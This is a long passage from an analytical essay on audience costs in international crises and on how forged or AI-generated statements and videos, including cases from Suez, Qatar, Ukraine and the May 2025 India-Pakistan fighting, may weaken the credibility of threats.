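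An earlier experiment, reported in Takei (2024), *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, isolated the effect of publicity. It described crises to 1,203 US citizens and randomly varied many features, including whether the leader had made a threat in public or in private. Both kinds of threat made respondents think the country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. If governments reason the same way, a threat would keep most of its effect even if nobody could trust the public record, provided the leader could still deliver it privately.

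### What happened to leaders who retreated

Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in actual crises have found few. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) reviewed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states and studied in detail the ones that looked most favourable to the theory. It found hardly any sign that publics punished leaders simply for failing to carry out a threat.

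Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956, in which an explicit public threat failed visibly. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt. They then issued an ultimatum demanding that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along the canal. Egypt refused. The British and French bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

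The British public seems not to have punished the prime minister, Anthony Eden, as heavily as expected for backing down over Suez. In a poll taken on 1 and 2 November, 44 per cent of Britons thought the military action wrong and 37 per cent approved of it. After the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with Eden's handling of the situation. By December, 53 per cent thought Britain had been right to stop, and 34 per cent thought it should have continued. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, and the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. The Labour opposition, which had opposed the use of force from the beginning, attacked Eden for using it rather than for backing down.

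President Jimmy Carter suffered politically after the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard argue that his empty threat was not the reason. His approval rating rose from 32 to 61 per cent in the first weeks after Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans wanted stronger action. Carter threatened military action to free the hostages only in April, after the public had already turned hawkish. Voters were angry about his weak policy and would probably have been angry even if he had made no threat.

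Snyder and Borghard give four reasons why audience costs are rare:

- Leaders dislike committing themselves and leave loopholes in their threats.
- Publics care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier statement.
- Publics worry about national honour whether or not anyone has made an explicit threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not think about the other side's voters in the way the theory requires.

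The first of these draws on an older study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which making a threat committed a leader who wasn't already committed. Leaders warned of unspecified "grave consequences" much more often than they explicitly threatened force. Those who issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012) reached similar conclusions after examining great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to quotations in the course notes *Audience costs*, he tested whether the adversary understood that democratic leaders would find it hard to back down for fear of audience costs. The Cuban Missile Crisis is an awkward case for the theory. Fearon used President Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade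 as a motivating example, but Takei and colleagues cite Trachtenberg's evidence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not take American domestic politics seriously into account.

Slantchev, in a reply to Trachtenberg, objects that leaders' efforts to avoid audience costs suggest that they fear them. If so, the theory predicts few punished retreats in the record. Snyder and Borghard considered an earlier version of this argument in 2011 and concluded that it went too far. The theory needs leaders to run some risk of punishment, and some leaders do retreat, so researchers can observe whether audiences punish them.

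Suez is strong evidence that a democratic leader can abandon a clear ultimatum and survive. But the decisive test that Snyder and Borghard looked for, in which a public opposes a threat and then punishes the leader for not carrying it out, may hardly ever arise, because leaders seldom make threats that their voters oppose. Its absence from the record is therefore little evidence of what a hawkish public would do. When a hawkish public punishes a leader for backing down, observers cannot tell a penalty for inconsistency from a penalty for weakness, and the leader may fear the combined penalty without caring how much comes from each.

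Sawada and colleagues similarly distinguish between whether audience costs exist and how large they are. They list a substantial body of research consistent with audience costs, but say the evidence is thinner that these costs are typically large enough to commit a leader to fighting. They refer readers to a review by Hoshiro and a meta-analysis by Tang, both from 2026.

### How large the cost would have to be

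In the bargaining model, the decision to bluff depends on the ratio between the penalty for retreat and the value of the prize, which cannot be worked out from a survey that measures only a fall in approval. In the illustration from the previous section, an unresolved leader valued the prize at 10, and bluffing stopped being worthwhile only when the penalty reached 15. Nobody knows how many points of approval a president would trade for a canal, an ally or a disputed island. The answer must also depend on circumstances. A drop of 22 points might end a career if it came a week before an election, but might fade by polling day if it came three years earlier.

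The survey questions are narrow as well. Levy and colleagues asked about the president's handling of one situation, which is easier to condemn than a whole presidency. Snyder and Borghard add that the format draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage of a real crisis may not. Respondents read in a few sentences that the president made a threat and then did nothing, whereas British voters during the 1956 Suez crisis were also thinking about oil, the pound and a possible war with the Soviet Union.

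Audience costs can create resolve where none existed only if retreat is worse for the leader than war, which is a still harder test. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz showed audience costs exist but did not compare them with the cost of going to war. In two large experiments on representative samples, they measured approval of the leader after every possible outcome, including war.

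Levy and colleagues found 29 per cent approval after an unexplained retreat. If approval would be 60 per cent after a quick victory and 15 per cent after a costly failure, a leader who cared only about average approval would fight when the chance of victory was above about 31 per cent. If the leader could instead retreat with an accepted excuse, at 65 per cent approval, retreating would be better than even certain victory. Having a believable excuse therefore affects this leader's decision far more than a change of a few points in the penalty for an unexplained retreat.

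### What a public needs in order to punish

Every respondent in these experiments knows what the leader said and did and has no reason to doubt it, so the penalties they report are close to a best case for the theory. Outside a survey, people can punish an empty threat only if they hear about it, agree on what happened, and are willing to hold it against a leader they may otherwise support.

On the first condition, Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the theory implicitly requires a free press as well as elections, because without a free press the public cannot reliably learn whether a leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed.

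Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, considers how citizens could learn enough to judge their leader. They can listen to politicians, but the leader and the opposition both have reasons to mislead them. Or they can rely on the media, which in Slantchev's model are noisy and possibly biased. Citizens' information is therefore imperfect even without fabrication, and the relevant question is how much worse synthetic media make it.

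The second condition, a shared account, can fail even when everyone has seen the same news, because people can agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to backing down. Snyder and Borghard list ways leaders obscure a retreat. A leader can claim that the rival's action was not of the kind the threat covered, that a smaller measure fulfilled the threat, or that the real response will come later. *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* (2026) adds a modern version. Public enthusiasm for cyber power gives leaders more flexibility in a crisis, so a leader who threatened something larger may escape punishment by launching a minor cyberattack.

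Partisanship can affect the third condition, because a president's own supporters may have heard the threat and recognised the retreat but still prefer their president to the alternative. They may also be the most willing to accept an excuse.

Together, these conditions shrink the penalty more than any one of them would alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of the public hears about both the threat and the retreat, that 80 per cent of those people accept that the leader backed down, and that half of those who accept it are loyal supporters who will not punish the leader. If the other half react as strongly as the average respondent did, the 22-point penalty shrinks to about 6 (22 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5). If fabricated videos and disputes over authenticity then reduced the share who accept the facts from 80 to 60 per cent, the penalty would fall to a little under 5.

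That is a quarter of the remaining penalty for backing down, but only about a point and a half of approval. Fabrication reduces the penalty most, in absolute terms, in a country with an attentive public and weak party loyalty. It has less effect where most voters are inattentive or too partisan to change their minds, because the penalty there is already small.

### The democratic advantage and its possible erosion

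The most direct argument that changes in the media will damage crisis bargaining builds on Fearon's suggestion that democracies can signal more clearly than other states. In *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, Morse and Pratt (2025) use "information disorder" to mean a media environment in which anyone can produce content cheaply, false material spreads fast, and algorithms promote whatever is sensational. They date its beginnings to the 2010s, when social media displaced traditional news gatekeepers, and say generative AI has since intensified it.

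They argue that to hold leaders accountable, democratic publics must learn what a leader did, assess the consequences, and reward or punish accordingly. To punish their own side, people must also encounter information that they would rather not believe. Those who get their news from social media are more likely to see material that confirms what they already think, and false content may distort their picture of what the government has done. Leaders then face weaker constraints. If democratic leaders' threats are credible because voters would punish a bluff, those threats become less credible as punishment becomes less likely.

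Morse and Pratt expect authoritarian governments to suffer less, because these governments already filter what their citizens see and can use the same tools against other countries. They think a flood of new sources could make leaders more accountable where the state used to control or censor the media. The danger is greatest in established democracies with relatively open and mature media.

This claim is theoretical and conditional. Morse and Pratt argue that if information disorder disrupts accountability in democracies, democracies' bargaining advantage is likely to deteriorate. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute how much false content changes political opinions, and cite several studies that found little or no effect. They also note comparatively little evidence on how these changes affect foreign policy decisions or bargaining between states. They propose studying whether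 political elites, who have intelligence reports and other ways of checking facts, are vulnerable at all.

Democracies' advantage in crises may never have been large. The best evidence for it is Kurizaki and Whang's estimate that audience costs were higher for democratic leaders between the world wars. Other statistical studies have reported that democracies do better in crises, but Snyder and Borghard cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser that found that the databases behind several of these studies consist largely of cases in which leaders made no relevant threat. In the experiment by Takei and colleagues, Americans expected a dictator to lose slightly more approval for an empty threat than an elected leader would (30.0 points against 27.1), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

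According to Takei and colleagues, the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most types of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. The audience in such a state may be a small elite that can hold the ruler to account. Ordinary citizens may matter too, since experiments in China and Russia suggest that people there also disapprove of empty threats. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) reconstructs the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal and argues that a wave of online nationalism helped China deter Philippine resistance.

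Crises could become more dangerous even if democracies did not have clearly higher audience costs to begin with, because stability depends on how much each side's threats convey, not on which side's threats convey more. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs country by country instead of using democracy as a proxy. In their model, higher audience costs make a country more willing to start disputes, since it knows that it will be able to stand firm. They also discourage its opponents from starting disputes, and this effect is larger, so higher audience costs would mean more peace worldwide. By the same reasoning, a general fall in audience costs would make the world less peaceful.

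Weeks's argument also suggests that fabricated media should reduce audience costs least where they depend on elites, and most where they depend on large publics following events from a distance. Members of a ruling party's inner circle can remember what the leader promised in a closed meeting and do not need a video to establish it. That pattern would support Morse and Pratt's view that democracies are more exposed. It would also apply to an autocracy whose signals depend on popular anger, as China's did at Scarborough Shoal.

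Democracies may be able to make threats believable even if voters don't punish inconsistency. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz argues that a democratic government's threat is convincing when the opposition party openly supports it, and doubtful when the opposition does not. The Suez crisis fits this argument well. Nasser's adviser Mohammed Heikal recalled that Nasser watched films of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square and then dropped plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Nasser learned something true about British resolve from the public footage, but it was that Britain was divided over Eden's threat, not that voters would punish Eden for abandoning it.

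## Forged statements and forged events

A forged signal is a statement or act that people attribute to a government that did not make it. It can be a deepfake of a president, a cheapfake, or a typed press release on a hacked website. Anyone wanting to mislead Nasser with an antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square in 1956 would have had to stage it, whereas a forger in 2026 can generate footage of one.

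A bluffer risks an audience cost for backing down, but a forger does not, because any punishment falls on the leader whose name or face is on the forgery. Raising the penalty for backing down therefore does not reduce forgery.

### Threats, retreats and provocations

A forged threat makes a government look more willing to fight than it is. In the bargaining model, a challenger that believes a forged threat may leave alone a defender that would not have fought. The challenger misses an easy gain, but the mistake does not cause a war. Forged threats are more dangerous when the state that hears them fears an attack, because it may then mobilise or strike first.

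A forged retreat makes a resolved government look ready to give way. It could be a fake order to surrender, admission of heavy losses or offer of talks. A challenger that believes the forgery may attack a defender that will in fact fight.

A forged provocation is an attack, atrocity or insult that never happened. It can cause a war without changing what anyone believes about the other side's resolve, because it makes doing nothing more costly. In the model, staying out brings the challenger nothing. Suppose that an angry public would instead make staying out cost the challenger's leader *d*. Using the same symbols as before, attacking is then worthwhile when

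*v* > (*μc* − *d*)/(1 − *μp*).

The larger *d* is, the less a challenger needs to want the prize to attack. Once *d* is as large as *c*, the cost of war, a challenger will attack even if it is certain of a fight and wants the prize only slightly. A forged provocation can therefore make deterrence fail even when the threat is genuine and the challenger fully believes it.

### How much forgery a threat can withstand

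In the earlier illustration with an audience cost of 16, only the 40 resolved defenders in every 100 make threats, and war occurs in 16 per cent of crises. Suppose forgers fabricate threats from 20 per cent of the 60 silent defenders, or 12 of them, and challengers cannot tell these from real ones. Challengers then hear 52 threats, 40 of them from resolved defenders, so a defender who appears to make a threat still has a 77 per cent chance of being resolved (40/52).

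Cautious challengers attack only when they put that chance below one half, so they continue to hold back, and war still occurs in 16 per cent of crises. The one effect of the forgeries is that twelve unresolved defenders now appear to have made threats, and about seven of them keep a prize they would otherwise have lost to a cautious challenger.

Forgery also gives unresolved defenders no new reason to bluff. Bluffing still yields an average of −0.4, while silence now gives them a one-in-five chance of being protected by a forged threat. If the defender's own public knows that the threat is a forgery, silence yields an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

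More generally, let *q* be the share of defenders that are resolved and *f* the share of silent defenders that forgers credit with a threat. The chance that a defender is resolved, given that the challenger has heard a threat, is

*μ* = *q*/(*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

With *q* at 0.4, this falls below one half only when *f* is above two thirds. Forged threats then outnumber real ones, cautious challengers ignore all threats, and war occurs in 40 per cent of crises, as it would if nobody could signal. In this example, a rise in forgery from zero to 60 per cent would cause no extra wars, while a rise from 65 to 70 per cent would cause 24 more in every 100 crises.

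That margin of safety depends heavily on the invented numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Forgery rate above which threats stop deterring cautious challengers |
|---|---|
| Original illustration | 67% |
| Only 10% of defenders are resolved | 11% |
| Challengers hold back only if at least 80% sure of a fight | 17% |
| Challengers hold back if at least 30% sure of a fight | No rate is high enough |
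| Challengers learn of half the forgeries before they decide | No rate is high enough |

Forged threats do the most damage to credibility when real threats are rare. If only 10 defenders in 100 are resolved, a 20 per cent forgery rate among the other 90 produces 18 forged threats alongside 10 real ones, and the chance that a threat is backed by resolve falls to 36 per cent.

Cautious challengers, which hold back at lower odds of a fight, are harder to mislead into attacking. But the more challengers a believable threat would deter, the more wars follow if challengers stop believing threats. If 80 per cent of challengers were cautious instead of 60 per cent, and the audience cost were high enough to prevent bluffing, the share of crises ending in war would rise from 8 to 40 per cent when challengers stopped believing threats.

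Timing could matter more than either. What matters is the forgery rate when the rival decides, and a forger can time a release for that moment. An intelligence agency that releases a single fake in the hour after an ultimatum hardly changes the yearly average, but it may leave the rival with one real statement, one false one, and no time to check them. Quick exposure weakens forgeries. If challengers learned of half the forgeries in time, they would believe only 30 forged threats, against 40 real ones, even if a threat were forged for every silent defender.

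Forged retreats have no comparable margin of safety. Suppose a fake retraction follows one in five genuine threats and challengers believe it. Cautious challengers then attack resolved defenders in another 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 4.8 per cent of crises, and the share of crises that end in war rises from 16 to about 21 per cent. A challenger who reasons carefully should doubt the retraction, because in this example only resolved defenders make threats and they never withdraw them. But real leaders sometimes back down, so a challenger cannot dismiss every apparent retreat.

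### Whether people notice a fake

The calculation assumes that challengers cannot tell forged threats from real ones. Experiments suggest that ordinary viewers can do so to some extent. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes. They misjudged deepfakes more often than real videos but were equally confident about both.

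Other studies report accuracy both above and below these figures. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged 40 clips from each of two research collections. On one collection they were right 63 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent when they saw the same clips again in a procedure that gave them feedback. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether the speaker in a video really was the named person, a task closer to the problem in a crisis. They were right 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent on fakes.

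People did better than automated detectors in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026). They missed about 29 per cent of the fakes, but 99 per cent of the clips they called fake were fake. Photographs seem to be harder to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake photographs of faces and concluded that untrained people often did little better than chance on high-quality fakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues which found that people recognise manipulated videos less reliably than authentic ones, and that brief training helps only a little.

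Even this modest ability would make forged threats much less effective. Suppose that a challenger judges clips as well as the participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* and ignores every clip it thinks is fake. If forgers faked a threat from each of the 60 unresolved defenders, the challenger would believe about 17 of the forgeries and 32 of the 40 genuine threats, so most of the threats it believed would still be real. Dismissing the other eight genuine threats would be a separate danger.

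These accuracy figures may be too high for the fakes of 2026. *Fooling the Mind Twice* used two collections that date from 2020 and 2021, according to *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*. Participants in such experiments also know that some clips are fake, a warning that someone scrolling through news of an air raid has not had. On the other hand, a person outside the laboratory can wait for a denial or consider whether the speaker would plausibly say such a thing, and a government can call the speaker's office.

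### Whether video persuades more than text

Forgers could already write false quotations. AI video adds to the danger only if people find it more convincing than text or it reaches people whom text would not.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, tested whether the format of a false claim affects its credibility. They showed 982 people in the United States false claims about either the disappearance of the airliner MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Format made no difference for the MH370 claims, but participants found video more credible than text or pictures for the Ukraine claims. According to a summary of the study, the videos were real footage in a false context, and the AI material consisted of still images. The result is therefore evidence that cheapfakes can be persuasive in a war, but it leaves open whether AI video would be more persuasive.

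*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested deepfakes about invented political scandals, which a first-year undergraduate made quickly with tools available online. The study's 443 participants encountered the scandals as video, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes gave some people false memories of the scandals and in some cases lowered their stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

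A fake may also influence people who do not find it credible. In *Beyond Credibility*, 802 people saw the same politician deliver the same false message in a deepfake, a crude manipulation or a genuine video with a false context. Participants rated the deepfake and the crude manipulation low in credibility, but both led people to hold a false belief, and the deepfake also worsened their opinion of the politician. A public that does not believe a fake video of a foreign leader making a threat might therefore still become more hostile to that leader.

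None of these experiments put anyone in the position of a government deciding whether to fight. They suggest that, for ordinary audiences, a deepfake has at most a modest advantage over a well-placed lie in another format. AI may contribute more by letting people make forgeries faster and in greater numbers.

### Qatar, Ukraine and the Philippines

The forgery with the gravest diplomatic consequences so far involved no synthetic video. In May 2017 hackers broke into Qatar's state news agency and published remarks that the emir had supposedly made at a military ceremony. The forged text had him praising Iran as a regional power and speaking warmly of Hamas, both provocations to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar announced the hack within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting the remarks as genuine. On 5 June Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations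 with Qatar and closed their borders, ports or airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

The forgery probably did not deceive the governments that acted after it. They had heard Qatar's denial almost two weeks before they acted, and three of them had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014 over similar grievances. The Washington Post later reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, at least one of the governments that cited the remarks attributed to the emir knew they were false. In that case, the forgery served as a public justification for a decision made on other grounds, and exposing it could not change that decision.

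The Zelenskyy deepfake of March 2022 was a forged call to surrender, aimed mainly at Ukrainian soldiers. It failed quickly. Ukraine's government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, the head and voice seemed wrong, and Zelenskyy posted a reply the same day. No Ukrainian unit is known to have laid down its arms because of it. Soldiers could also see their president speaking from Kyiv every day, so they had other evidence that Ukraine was still fighting. A leader who rarely appears in public, or who has lost communications in an attack, would find it harder to rebut such a video.

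In April 2024 a video on a streaming site carried a synthetic recording of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, apparently ordering his armed forces to act against a foreign country. It appeared during a series of confrontations with China in the South China Sea. The president's communications office announced on 23 April that he had given no such order. China is not known to have changed its military posture in response to the video. Chinese commanders could also watch for the ship movements that a real order would have caused, and there were none.

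### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 were a much harder test, because both states have nuclear weapons and many forgeries appeared during the missile strikes. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs the military events.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India suspended the two countries' treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus, and Pakistan warned it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war.

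On 1 May, before the first strike, an X user posted a deepfake of a third country's leader, President Trump, threatening to "erase Pakistan" if it attacked India. *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies online extremism and disinformation, recorded 793,300 views of the clip. X users attached a correction in less than a day through Community Notes, the site's system for adding context to posts.

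Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. It avoided military targets and described the strikes as "non-escalatory". Pakistan's air defences then appear to have shot down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. On each of the next two nights Pakistan seems to have sent drones into India, though its spokesmen denied it. India retaliated with drones against Pakistani air defences. Because of the denials, people in Pakistan saw India's retaliation as fresh aggression. Official secrecy alone had left the two publics with different accounts of who was escalating.

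The best-known forgery, which appeared on 8 May, showed Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, regretting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. According to a transcript by Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, the fake Chaudhry also said that Pakistan did not believe in war and urged its counterparts to choose dialogue. The forgery made Pakistan appear to be backing down, but the real Chaudhry had claimed that day that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones and had promised a response that would be "visible, loud, and undeniable", as The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) reports.

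A deepfake video appeared to show Pakistan admitting that it had lost two fighter jets. Alt News traced the footage to a press conference on 27 December 2024. Someone had added an AI-generated voice to it. In *Misinformation war rages online amid India-Pakistan tensions* (Hogan, 2025), Nighat Dad, who runs a Pakistani digital rights group, called the lip movements nearly perfect and said that only the dialect and pronunciation of the Urdu gave the video away. But the forensic specialist Hany Farid found clear mismatches between the mouth and the sound, according to Chatterjee in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*.

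Exposing the video took about a day. On 8 May an analyst on X said it had been altered, and Chatterjee's fact-check, with Farid's findings, appeared at 1.15 pm on 9 May. In the meantime News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip, and the Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal had reported the admission as fact. They later deleted or rewrote their reports.

The video's audience is easy to overstate. By 14 May, the most viewed post on X that ISD found had 824,800 views and 1,300 likes, and the next had 365,000 views. Neither carried a Community Note. Views can far outnumber shares. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) reports that an AI-generated image of Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins had 9.6 million views but 12,700 reposts. Describing those views as shares would overstate sharing about 750-fold. View counts on X can also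 understate the Chaudhry video's reach, because it circulated on WhatsApp too (Soch Fact Check, 2025), where outsiders cannot count viewers.

No public evidence shows that India's government acted on the video. NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* looked for an Indian government or army statement about the two aircraft and found none. India's air force could also learn what it had shot down from its own radar and pilots. If India's leaders had thought Pakistan was suing for peace, one might expect the military campaign to have slackened, but it did not.

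Deepfakes made up a small part of the false material. The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM published 101 fact-checks that month, 69 of them about the conflict. According to BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025), 64 per cent of the 101 involved old or unrelated material, and only 13 involved AI. These figures cover only the claims BOOM chose to check, but Khan and colleagues also found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides. Their examples include Israeli air strikes on Gaza presented as Indian strikes on Pakistan, and combat scenes from video games. Pakistan's government posted a montage containing a clip from the game Arma III, which received 2.4 million views, according to ISD.

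Television gave the most authority to the false claims that took the least effort to make. On 9 May the Hindi channel Times Now Navbharat announced that Indian forces had entered Pakistan, while its anchor clapped. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) describes this broadcast and others that reported invasions of Karachi and Islamabad. Neither country's army had crossed the border. Other channels falsely reported a coup in Pakistan and the arrest of its army chief, General Asim Munir.

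Several kinds of evidence seemed to support the false claim that Karachi's port had been destroyed. An X post on 8 May said that the port was in ashes and gained 2 million views over four days. Another user illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia, and that video had 2.9 million views. At least ten Indian news channels reported the attack. On 9 May the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, but the port authorities blamed the announcement on a hack. Hogan reports that false stories of attacks caused panic in Karachi and Peshawar, until residents began posting videos of themselves calmly drinking tea.

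Pakistanis would see a false report of an Indian invasion as a provocation, while Indians would see it as a victory. It could have pushed Pakistan's leaders to retaliate, or made it harder for India's to stop while their public thought they were winning. Khan and colleagues say that online disinformation did feed into escalation, but their evidence is a set of posts and broadcasts, none of which they connect to a military decision. Khan, Khan and colleagues later studied several platforms in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, and state that they did not measure the effect on public opinion, let alone on governments.

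The crisis reached its height on the night of 9 May. American officials had already seen alarming intelligence, and Vice President J.D. Vance had telephoned Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn him that dramatic escalation was highly likely. At about 1.45 am in Pakistan, the country's chief military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed on its own territory, five of them in Amritsar. The Stimson Center paper found no evidence for this. It suggests that Pakistan may have been preparing a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of an Indian one. If the claim was a pretext, the most consequential forged provocation of the crisis was an official's spoken statement.

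About 45 minutes later India hit Nur Khan airbase, near the Pakistani capital, one of at least 11 sites it struck that night. Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases, apparently with little effect. Indian commanders said their strikes were a response to the continuing drone attacks.

The fighting ended through direct contacts between officials. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that oversees nuclear weapons, and within about three hours the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Munir and to India's foreign minister. Pakistan's director-general of military operations tried to reach his Indian counterpart on the hotline between the two army headquarters. The two spoke briefly at 1.15 pm Indian time and agreed at 3.30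 pm to a ceasefire. Trump announced it at 5.25 pm, and India confirmed it about half an hour later.

One report might link the false stories to these contacts. An Indian journalist reported that Pakistan raised fears of an imminent attack on Karachi port in a hotline conversation on the morning of 10 May. Television had been falsely reporting the port's destruction for two days. But the Indian navy was manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean as a show of force, so Pakistan had reason to worry even without the broadcasts. The journalist may also have got the facts of the call wrong, according to the Stimson Center paper.

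Little is yet publicly known about either government's deliberations, and leaders may have felt pressure from misled publics that no document records. But the strikes, the aircraft losses, the drone raids and the American calls are enough to explain the main turns in the known sequence of events, without any forgery.

Forgery continued after the ceasefire. A deepfake of Trump accusing India of breaking the truce had more than 344,000 views on Facebook by 27 May (Full Fact, *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake*, 2025). In August, a fake video showed India's air chief admitting the loss of six fighters. The Indian government's fact-checkers debunked it (The News Minute, *PIB debunks deepfake video falsely attributing fighter jet losses*).

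### Towns that Russia had not captured

Russian forces in Ukraine have used AI to fake evidence of victories. Bern (2026) described the practice in September in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the front line. By November the institute had identified 35 videos that Russian units and military bloggers had probably generated or altered with AI, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

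The most prominent clip concerned Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region. Russian commanders told President Vladimir Putin in October that they had taken it, and Putin announced its capture. The Defence Ministry circulated footage of a soldier waving a Russian flag from a ruined building. In the footage, the flag jumps so that its opposite edge is attached to the pole. Ukrainian officials denied the capture on 20 October, and nearly three weeks after Putin's announcement Ukrainian troops still held their lines in the town. In July a blogger had posted a similar clip from outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz, in which an oversized soldier vanishes. The ministry said a week later that Russian forces had captured the village, when Ukraine's general staff said they were 10 kilometres away.

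In the bargaining model, a forged victory misrepresents *p*, the chance of winning, rather than resolve. If Ukraine or its supporters believed Ukrainian defences were collapsing, they might accept worse terms. Daniel Mealie, who leads the institute's work on satellite and video evidence, said the clips help to present an eventual Russian victory as inevitable. Ukraine's commanders are the least likely to be fooled, since they know where their troops are. Foreign publics and politicians have less information to judge the clips by.

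Mealie also thought individual units were making the videos on their own initiative. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs gave commanders a reason to invent them. According to one, each officer boasts of a capture to the next one up, and the army then plans its next operation as if its troops still held the place. If so, a government has acted on false information from its own side. But officers could make the same boasts to their superiors without any video, so it is unclear how much the fakes add.

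Public exposure has not ended the practice. On 15 November, six days after the Financial Times published its findings, a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka. Katola (2026) reports in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that the institute cited it as AI-doctored, and that the clip credited a Russian army corps the institute had already linked to suspected fakes.

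## Genuine statements that are disbelieved or disowned

Once people know that convincing fakes are easy to make, a genuine statement can lose its force even if nobody has forged anything. This harms leaders who mean what they say when a rival doesn't believe the statement is real, but it helps leaders who were bluffing when they deny having made it.

### When a rival doubts a true threat

In the earlier illustration with an audience cost of 16, defenders make 40 genuine threats in every 100 crises. If challengers dismissed a quarter of these threats as fabrications, they could not tell the ten resolved defenders who made them from the 60 unresolved ones who stayed silent. A defender in this group would have only a one-in-seven chance of being resolved, so cautious challengers would attack. Because they make up 60 per cent of all challengers, the number of wars per 100 crises would rise by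 six, from 16 to 22.

A forged retreat has the same effect, because it makes a resolved defender look unresolved. Each additional 10 per cent of genuine threats that challengers dismiss adds 2.4 wars per 100 crises, and war occurs in 40 per cent of crises when challengers believe no threats. Forged threats, by contrast, cause no extra wars until they are very common.

Ordinary viewers dismiss genuine videos at about this rate. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* judged 21 per cent of real videos to be fake, which in the illustration would mean war in about 21 per cent of crises. But they had only the clip to judge from, while a government can check whether the speaker's ministers and armed forces are behaving as if the threat were real.

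Disbelief also makes bluffing less attractive, because challengers may dismiss a bluffer's threat too. If they dismiss a quarter of all threats, a bluffer keeps the prize only 45 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.75), and bluffing stops being worthwhile at an audience cost of about 8 instead of 15. With an audience cost of 10, disbelief would therefore end bluffing, and war would rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. This assumes that the leader's own public still knows the threat was real. If the public doubts it as well, the penalty for retreat also shrinks.

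### Netanyahu in March 2026

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spent several days in March 2026 trying to show that he was alive. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces the rumour of his death to the second week of the US-Israeli war against Iran. On 9 March, social media users claimed that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother, and illustrated the claim with unrelated footage. A story that Netanyahu's home had been attacked seems to have come from Tasnim, an Iranian news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards.

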